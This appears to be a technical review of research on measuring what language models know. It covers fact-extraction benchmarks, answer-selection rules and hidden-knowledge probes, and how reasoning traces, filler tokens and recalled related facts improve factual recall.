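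The prompt asks for facts as triples and suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for obscure ones. If the model doesn't know the subject, it should return an empty list. Checking the answers requires a reference collection for each subject, made up of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A second model extracted about 110 reference triples per subject from these sources.

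To measure precision, the software finds the ten most relevant passages for each of the model's triples. A judge model, Gemma 4 26B, decides whether the passages support the triple, contradict it or do neither. Precision is the share of the model's triples that the passages support. Recall is the share of reference triples that follow from what the model wrote.

Giordano and Razniewski checked the judge by giving it triples taken from the Wikipedia articles themselves, and it accepted 91.5%. When they replaced each triple's object with one from another subject, it accepted only 2.2%. The judge agreed with human markers on 80% of a small sample. It therefore rarely accepts a false triple, but it misses some true ones. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, and got no credit because the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

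Recall is a share of a limited collection rather than of everything true about a subject. Twenty web documents contained about 41% of the information in 200. The figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures of knowledge:

| Model on BeQu | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
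| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 16.2 |

GPT-5 Nano has the highest precision of the 20 models because it writes about four triples per subject, while Gemini 3 Flash writes about 45. Across all the models, however, the number of triples had no significant correlation with F1.

### What changes the answers

Giordano and Razniewski compared three models on ten domains, and all three had their highest F1 on events and their lowest on people. GPT-5.4 scored 54.2 on events and 23.2 on people. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, and for at most 16 subjects in any other domain. These empty lists may reflect training to avoid making claims about individuals rather than a lack of stored facts.

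The prompt format changed the balance between precision and recall. When GPT-5.4 had to use a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web data, its precision rose from 70.9% to 83.9%, but its recall fell from about 25% to 11.7%. Llama 4 Scout did best when it was first asked which relations apply to the subject and then asked for each object separately, which raised its F1 from 11.4 to 19.8. Given a single open request, the model had evidently left out facts that it could supply when asked about particular relations.

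More reasoning helped one of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 rose from 28.6 at low effort to 43.8 at high effort, as recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% and precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. At low effort it gave no answers for 90 of the 500 subjects, compared with 15 at high effort, and wrote half as many triples as it did at high effort. Some of its gain therefore comes from answering more often. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by no more than three points.

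A comparison of successive GPT models on 200 subjects gives the clearest sign that this kind of test measures more than stored knowledge. F1 was 16.5 for GPT-5, 41.7 for GPT-5.1 and 23.4 for GPT-5.2, with most of the change in recall. A change in how readily the models list facts is the more likely explanation, since it is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 had lost nearly half of what GPT-5.1 knew.

BeQu also includes 100 invented subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 wrote triples for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A model can evidently make up plausible facts, so a long answer isn't evidence of knowledge until someone checks it.

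### An encyclopedia written from memory

BeQu still supplies the subjects, while *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) lets the model choose those too. It first asked GPT-5-mini, without any search, for an encyclopedia article about the engineer Vannevar Bush. The software collected the links in the article, removed duplicates and generic terms, and asked for an article on each remaining subject. Repeating this produced about a million articles. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 120,000 each, starting from the same subject, and only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections.

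To check an article, a judge model splits it into up to ten claims. The software searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording can't influence which evidence it finds. The judge then marks each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to verify from that evidence. In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, 567 were about subjects with a Wikipedia page. Using Wikipedia as evidence, the judge marked 68.4% of the claims in those articles as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as impossible to verify.

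The share of supported claims fell from 94% for subjects one link away from Bush to 56% for those six links away. Claims that Wikipedia could neither confirm nor refute rose from 4% to 43%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model isn't making more false claims about distant subjects and that the evidence doesn't cover the facts the model has learned.

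That conclusion is too strong, because Wikipedia is also unlikely to mention or refute an invented detail about an obscure subject. In their later paper on the public website, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), they acknowledge that the evidence can't distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention. BeQu's invented subjects are a good reason to take the possibility of invention seriously.

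Having GPT-5-mini write a fact sheet before each article cut the unverifiable share from 6.0% to 3.4% in a test of 500 articles. Raising its reasoning budget from minimal to low made the articles less accurate in all four setups tested, apparently because the model added speculative details.

Since the model generates each article only once, with greedy decoding, Saeed and Razniewski suggest also asking it direct questions about the same subjects. Facts that the model leaves out of its article but gives when asked directly would show how much an open request misses.

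## Choosing one answer from many

A user who has drawn many answers to one question needs a selection rule, which returns one of them without using the gold answer.

Selection rules also matter for measuring knowledge. If a score computed from the model consistently ranks right answers above wrong ones, the model probably stores something about those facts, even if it rarely produces the right answers. *Inside-Out* bases its definition of knowledge on this idea, and later studies have questioned how much its result depends on how the researchers trained the score.

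### Selection rules

The simplest rule is to return one sample at random. Its expected accuracy is that of a single sample, which makes it a useful baseline.

Majority vote returns the most frequent answer. The software should merge surface forms first so that they don't split the vote.

One can also return the candidate with the highest probability, $P(a \mid q)$. Over many samples at temperature 1, the share with a given wording approaches the probability of that wording, so this rule and the vote usually agree. Unlike the vote, $P(a \mid q)$ can also score an answer that was never sampled.

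Because $P(a \mid q)$ is a product of token probabilities, it shrinks with every extra token, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the $n$th root for an answer of $n$ tokens:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}.$$

In the earlier example, "Charles Darwin" had a probability of 0.72. With two tokens, its normalised score is $\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.85$.

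P(True) is the model's own estimate of the probability that a candidate answer is correct. The software shows the model the question with one candidate answer and asks it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. P(True) is the probability of "A", rescaled so that the two letters' probabilities sum to 1.

A linear probe requires access to the model's activations. The software runs the model on the question followed by a candidate, takes the hidden state $h$ from one layer, and computes

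$$S(q, a) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ and $b$ come from training on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. None of the other rules needs marked answers.

Another option is to show the model several of its own answers and ask which is best. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, found that this works poorly. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, GPT-4o mini scored 80.9% with greedy decoding, 85.0% with a vote over four samples, and 80.5% when it chose the best of three samples. It scored 85.1% when it read the three samples and then wrote a new answer. Li and colleagues suggest that standard training gives models little practice in judging answers.

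### Knowledge as a ranking

Apart from random choice, all these rules rank the candidates, and in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by the quality of the ranking. For a question $q$, let $C$ be the set of right answers and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones, with each surface form counted separately. For a scoring rule $S$,

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|C| \, |W|} \sum_{a \in C} \sum_{b \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[ S(q,a) > S(q,b) \right],$$

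where the last term is 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. $K_q$ is therefore the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the score ranks the right way round. A fact's overall score, $K$, is the average of $K_q$ over different wordings of the question. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if even one is not.

A model has a different $K$ for each scoring rule. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, as $P(a \mid q)$, $P_{\text{norm}}$ and P(True) do. They call a score internal if it uses the model's intermediate computations, as a probe does. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

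The paper's worked example uses Gemma-2-9B and the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | $P(a \mid q)$ | $P_{\text{norm}}$ | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
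| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Under $P(a \mid q)$, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores lowest of all, so 3/8 of the pairs are ranked correctly. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces this to 2/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. "Volvo" scores above two, so the total is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so $K^* = 1$.

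The probe's highest score is only 0.465, so if the software accepted only answers above 0.5, it would reject all six candidates. This doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores. The example is also easier than it looks, since "Volvo" appears in the question. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the gold answer, but they kept this one because its gold answer is "Volvo Buses". A score that favoured names from the question would also have ranked both Volvo answers first.

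### How *Inside-Out* tested three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered about 1,700 test questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 for every question.

The wrong answers also came from sampling. A model's own mistakes, such as "BMW", are much harder to reject than wrong spouses picked at random from the world's population, who could have been ruled out with almost any score.

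Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family, marked the answers by following a fixed series of steps. In a check against 1,080 answers marked by hand, 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the relation. Exact matching would have missed at least 60% of the right answers in every relation. Marking errors matter most for $K^*$, because one wrong label can turn a 1 into a 0.

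For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The exact gold answer was missing more often, for 64% of the questions, because the samples sometimes contained the right answer only in another form, as with "Volvo". Whenever the gold answer was missing, the researchers added it to the candidates before computing $K$.

### What each rule recovers

The table shows the accuracy of the answer that each rule selects from the 1,000 samples. The last column compares the average with greedy decoding, in percentage points.

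| Rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% | – |
| Random choice | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% | −7.9 |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% | +0.8 |
| $P(a \mid q)$ | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% | +1.1 |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% | +2.5 |
| Probe, gold answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% | +10.8 |
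| Perfect selection | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% | +23.1 |

Gekhman and colleagues describe the probe's gain as 12%, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute gain is 2.5 points and requires 1,000 samples per question. The probe beats $P(a \mid q)$ by 1.4 points on average and by half a point for Gemma.

Perfect selection would add 23.1 points, and the probe gains about a tenth of that. The samples therefore contain many right answers that none of the tested rules can pick out. The researchers suggest that some of these are guesses. If so, there may be no knowledge that a better rule could use to select them.

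Adding the correct answer to the candidates raises the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, a relative gain of 53% over greedy decoding. No user could get this result, because it requires already knowing the answer. It indicates how much accuracy is lost when the model never generates a correct answer that the probe would have picked.

The table omits P(True) and the length-normalised score. P(True) is the more serious omission because it had the highest $K$ of the external scores in every comparison. The probe may select answers better than P(True) does, but these accuracies don't show it.

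### The evidence for hidden knowledge

The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and every relation. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative too, so if the best external score had a $K$ of 0.50, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.70. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, Gekhman and colleagues divided each test set into 50 groups of questions and compared the two scores group by group. All 12 differences were statistically significant.

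A large gap in $K$ doesn't make the probe good at selecting answers. Gemma has the largest gap but gains the least from the probe, 1.0 point over greedy decoding compared with 3.3 for Llama. One reason is that selection depends only on the top candidate, while $K$ counts every pair. If a score ranks the one right answer second among 200 wrong ones, $K$ is 0.995 but the selected answer is still wrong. Another reason is that $K$ includes questions where the right answer is present only because the researchers added it.

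In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. Counting only questions where no sample was right and the gold answer had a probability below 0.01 lowers the figure to 7.2%. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would have about a 95% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers are probably rarer than that.

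Chance is unlikely to explain the 9%. Judging by the number of answers the researchers marked, each spouse question had more than 200 different candidates on average, and a random ordering of 200 candidates puts a given one first only 0.5% of the time. Questions with few candidates are easier to get right by chance, but they would have to be very common to produce 9%. It is harder to rule out that the probe learned to recognise right answers by something other than the model's knowledge of the fact.

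### What the probe could learn from its training

Unlike the external scores, the probe was trained for this task, using marked answers. As a precaution, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that don't appear in the test set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no one was the subject of a training question and the answer to a test question, or the reverse. A linear probe is also too simple to store many facts itself.

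These precautions don't stop common answers from recurring. Many artists share a record label and many products share a manufacturer, so the probe may have learned that certain companies are often right. This could raise $K$ for those two relations even if the model has no information about the particular artist or product. It explains the result for spouses poorly, because those answers seldom repeat and the probe still beat every external score.

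If a probe is trained on whatever answers a model happens to give, the examples are mostly right answers to familiar questions and wrong answers to unfamiliar ones. The probe can then do well by detecting familiarity, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the right example and a mistake sampled at temperature 2 as the wrong one.

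But this choice may create a shortcut of its own. The right examples were all greedy answers, so the probe could learn to favour answers to which the model assigns high probability. That wouldn't explain the 9%, because those gold answers were very improbable, but the probe may have relied on spelling instead. The researchers kept a training question only if the greedy answer exactly matched the dataset's gold answer, so every right example had the dataset's spelling. The wrong examples came from high-temperature sampling, which produces odder text. The gold answers that the researchers later added to the test candidates were also in the dataset's spelling.

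*Inside-Out* does not report the control suggested earlier for top-ranked tokens, but it would work here too. Researchers could add the gold answer from a different spouse question to the candidates and count how often the probe ranks it first. If the probe did so in 6% of questions, something other than knowledge of the fact would explain most of the 9%.

### Does the advantage survive stronger baselines?

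A fairer comparison would use the same marked answers to train a classifier on the output probabilities. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by combining several output-based signals in one baseline and then adding hidden states. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, they added 0.004 or less. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, so the hidden states did add information to the output-based signals, but only a little.

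Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most "hidden" knowledge is already present in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's scores for YES and NO, which required no training, reached 0.89. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage in AUROC was only 0.008.

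The cutoff argument doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*, because $K$ only compares candidates for the same question. A bias towards "correct" that affects all the candidates equally doesn't change their order. Also, Villuri and colleagues used logic and maze problems, so their figures are weak evidence of how well models recall facts.

Their other criticism is more relevant. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, matched or beat the probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing among four sampled answers to reasoning problems. The probe picked a right answer in 34 of 39 cases, compared with 35 for a selector that used only surface features and an expected 23 for random choice. Short names contain fewer such clues than long solutions, but *Inside-Out*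 would be more convincing with a baseline based on spelling and length.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, so a probe that judges proposed answers has an advantage over $P(a \mid q)$, which measures how readily the model produces them. The 40% gap doesn't depend on this advantage, because the best external score, P(True), also judges proposed answers.

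The advantage does matter for the 9%. Adding the gold answer gives the probe a name that the model never generated, and partial knowledge may then be enough to pick it out, as it could be when models chose a football club from a list. If a model knows only that a composer was Hungarian, and most of the spouses it sampled have English names, a Hungarian name would stand out.

The tests also used only one wording per question, although the definition of $K$ averages over all of them. Gekhman and colleagues say that more wordings would have taken too much computation, since each requires another 1,000 samples and new scores for all the candidates. They also say that they didn't optimise their prompts and that a better instruction might improve the results considerably. Wording changed the scores a lot in earlier sections, so another prompt might lead the model to produce some of the answers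 that never appeared, or help P(True) rank the candidates better.

No experiment can fully show that the definition is met, because it requires the internal score to beat every possible external score. *Inside-Out* tested three external scores with one set of prompts and found that the probe extracts information they do not. A different external score or set of prompts might still extract that information.

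### Later tests on models' own answers

A probe can predict correctness very well and still be useless for selection. If a model always got one half of its questions right and the other half wrong, a score that identified the two groups would have a perfect AUROC, because the usual calculation pools answers from all the questions. But every answer to a given question would get the same score. $K$ avoids this problem by comparing answers only within a question.

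Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built a test that largely removes the differences between questions. They asked two older models, Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged 55% to 59% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. On simple statements built from templates, the same kind of probe reached 83% for Llama 2. The result on TriviaQA is weak, even allowing for the fact that the probe had to classify each answer separately, which is harder than ranking a pair.

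In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test on recent models. They drew 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which both reason before answering, and selected the one with the highest probe score. *Inside-Out* took its questions from the EntityQuestions dataset.

| Accuracy with 32 samples | Majority vote | Probe | Perfect selection |
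|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 23.7% | 23.1% | 36.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 7.8% | 7.2% | 26.2% |

Across four datasets and two models, the probe beat the vote in three of eight comparisons, by at most one point. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 over all answers but 0.70 when comparing answers to the same question. Pooled over the four datasets, this within-question AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Counting how often an answer appeared gave 0.64 and 0.67.

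This isn't a strict replication, because Xi and colleagues took the hidden state just before the model wrote its answer and trained the probe on TriviaQA with about one answer per question. According to *Inside-Out*, this kind of training teaches a probe to recognise familiar questions. The weak within-question results are consistent with this, so they don't refute the original finding. They do show that a probe with a high AUROC may add nothing to a vote.

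It is also unclear how much a probe's success depends on the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states after it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, then made the same prediction from another model's hidden states. The other model's states usually worked about as well, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Where two models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. Activations therefore seem to contain some model-specific information about factual questions, but a high probe score can also come from general features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result, with hidden states improving predictions of correctness by only 2.4 points over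 features of the prompt.

### Picking a rule in practice

For a user who can see only the model's text, a sensible default is a majority vote that counts different wordings of the same answer together. Eight samples may be enough. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to state better-calibrated confidence, and on TriviaQA, samples after the eighth added little benefit. With 16 samples, the majority vote raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.6%. Choosing the single most confident answer gave 77.8%, and weighting each vote by its confidence gave 79.1%.

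A second model can also judge the candidates. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gives the main condition in its title. A stronger judge may well give the user a better answer, but the result then depends on what the judge knows, so it can't be used to measure the first model's knowledge.

A probe is worth considering as a selector only when the model is open, the questions are of one narrow type, and marked answers to questions of that type already exist. Before relying on the probe, one should test it on new questions against the vote, P(True) and a classifier based on surface features.

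Probes are better suited to deciding whether to trust the model on a question at all. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the hidden state after the question, before the model had written anything. Across three models, the probes separated facts that the model usually got right from facts it never got right in eight samples, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95. A system could use a probe's score to decide when to look a fact up instead of drawing more samples.

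## Letting the model reason before it answers

Most of the methods so far make the model answer straight away. Many recent models can first write a reasoning trace, which is text that works towards an answer. This clearly helps with arithmetic, where each line builds on the one before. It is less obvious why it should help a model recall the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, because that question has no steps to work through.

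The probabilities show how it could help. With reasoning, the model samples a trace $c$ and then an answer $a$ that depends on it, so the answer's overall probability is an average over all possible traces:

$$P_{\text{reasoning}}(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid q) \, P(a \mid q, c).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer has a probability of 0.001 without reasoning, and that one reasoning trace in 20 contains something that raises it to 0.6. The average probability with reasoning is then about 0.03. A single sample will rarely show the difference, but the chance of at least one right answer in 100 samples rises from about 0.10 to 0.96.

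### Switching reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and used Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade them.

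Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets. The gain often grew with $k$, as in the invented example. Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified nearly doubled. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out answers that are effectively unreachable without it.

Some answers that seem "unreachable" without reasoning may have been excluded by the sampling settings. Gemini-2.5-Flash ran with top-p sampling at 0.95 in both modes, while Qwen3-32B ran at 0.95 with reasoning and 0.8 without. Top-p sampling cuts off the least likely tokens, so without reasoning it can exclude a right answer from every sample. With reasoning, each trace leads to a new distribution, and the answer may survive in some of them. This truncation may therefore account for part of the widening gap between the two modes, especially for Qwen3-32B. Repeating the test without truncation would show how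 much.

To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues reduce each pair of curves to one number. It averages the relative gain in pass@k over all $k$ up to $N = 100$, with weights proportional to $k$. If $R_k$ is the pass@k score with reasoning and $D_k$ the score without it, then

$$\Omega(N) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k \left( R_k / D_k - 1 \right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k}.$$

Half of Ω's weight is on values of $k$ above about 70, so it hardly reflects the accuracy of a single answer. Ω also gives more credit for the same improvement when the starting accuracy is low, since a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100% and a rise from 50% to 60% as only 20%. Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B, the least accurate of the three models. Some of the difference comes from dividing by a lower starting accuracy, though the researchers take it as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge.

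If reasoning helped by breaking questions into steps, multi-step questions should benefit most. SimpleQA-Verified labels about a tenth of its questions as multi-step and also marks those that require reasoning. Measured by Ω, questions with either label gained no more from reasoning than the rest. However, the labelled group is small, so its confidence intervals are wide, and the interval for Gemini-2.5-Pro includes zero.

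Reasoning can help more when questions need several steps. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compares SimpleQA with FRAMES, whose questions often combine several facts (such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). Switching reasoning on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points on SimpleQA and 15.9 on FRAMES. Working through steps helps with multi-step questions, but it can't explain why accuracy also rises on questions that don't require it.

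### Meaningless filler text

Reasoning may help because it gives the model more computation. Each token the model generates takes another pass through all its layers, and later tokens can use the results. If the extra computation is enough on its own, the words in the reasoning trace shouldn't matter.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash. They let the model reason, replaced its trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer again. On SimpleQA-Verified, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with the filler. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 0.457 to 0.554.

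To check whether the model simply works better in reasoning mode because of its training, the researchers kept reasoning on but used "Let me think." only once. This did consistently worse than the long filler, so the length itself helps. In the Pennington example, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the right year, with it. The original trace only restated the question and planned a search. Long filler also led to 2018, while the single phrase led to a wrong answer.

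On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew, with some fluctuation, up to about 2,048 tokens and declined at 4,096 and beyond.

With its real traces, the model averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers dropped a few questions from each set. Filler therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. It never fully matched real reasoning on pass@k, probably in part because the filler is the same in every sample, while real traces lead the model in different directions.

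*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens on common question-answering and maths tests. Filler does help several recent models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% with filler on questions that require recalling one fact and doing an addition.

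### Recalling related facts

The traces for simple questions rarely contained a chain of logic. They listed candidate answers, planned searches or mentioned facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts make the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to remember. They call this factual priming and tested it on Gemini-2.5-Flash as follows:

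1. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracts the concrete facts from each trace.
2. A second step deletes any fact that only repeats the question.
3. A third step deletes statements that link either the gold answer or the model's own answer to the question. It keeps facts that mention the answer in another connection.
4. The model answers again with the remaining facts. They either replace its trace or appear in the prompt with reasoning switched off.
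5. For comparison, the model also answers with meaningless text of similar length.

In both versions, the facts did considerably better than the meaningless text. With reasoning off, a short list of facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list matched full reasoning and used far less text.

In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". Its reasoning trace listed all ten kings, and the filter removed the statement that named the tenth. When given the remaining facts, still without reasoning, the model correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. With meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king instead.

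This example also shows that facts can do more than help a model remember. A list of the first nine kings turns a question about a number into the easier task of naming the next king. If a list is missing only the answer, the omission also helps identify it.

Step 3 can also let the answer through when it appears in a fact about something else. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removes every fact mentioning the answer. The gain shrank but remained well above the gain from meaningless text, so leaked answers can't explain all of it.

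### When the recalled facts are false

A model can also make up facts in its trace. To see how this affects the answer, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each extracted fact separately with web search. They excluded traces with no facts or with facts it couldn't confirm or refute, and divided the rest by whether they contained any false fact.

| Share of traces ending in a right answer | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
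|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap may come from the questions, since a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no effect. If the line starts near zero, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time with correct facts does so about 42% or 43% of the time with a false one.

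The gap is therefore smaller within questions, and even that estimate may be too large. Some of the success rates come from only ten traces, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line whether or not false facts matter. The average difference within each question would be a safer measure. The comparison also doesn't show that false facts cause wrong answers, since both may result from a bad start to the trace. Planting false facts in otherwise good traces would test whether they do.

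The checker had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, which could penalise true but obscure facts. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 10%.

Gekhman and colleagues then estimated how accurate the model would be if a system kept only certain traces:

| Expected accuracy | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
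|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The selection in the last row depends on web search, so it doesn't measure what the model can do from memory, and a system with search could look up the answer instead. The selection in the middle row only requires detecting whether a trace contains facts, and it accounts for 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained on SimpleQA-Verified. Both selections are simulations based on 100 existing samples per question.

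### Training a model to recall by reasoning

Developers mostly train models to reason on mathematics and code, which may not teach them to retrieve stored facts well. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found slight evidence of this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of four models that already reason raised their scores on two sets of factual questions by 0.8 points on average, but lowered the mathematics scores of three of them.

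They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on trivia questions using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. For each question, the model wrote eight traces, each with an answer. An answer earned 1 point if it matched a reference answer exactly, 0.5 if it contained one, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for a wrong format. The content of the trace did not affect the reward. Training favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

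The table shows the scores before and after training. Under the lenient measure, a second model extracts one answer from the response, and that answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Exact matching | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (the training dataset) | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
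| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

Much of the gain under exact matching comes from the model learning to write a bare answer, which the reward encouraged. Gains in the lenient score are a better guide to recall, but they are smaller on the three datasets that the model didn't train on, and the gain on SimpleQA is not statistically significant. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces brought the lenient score on TriviaQA only to 63.8%, so most of the improvement came from the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

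Ma and Hewitt found that the trained model often just reached the right answer sooner, although its traces on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average. Its reasoning does not look better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's entire trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

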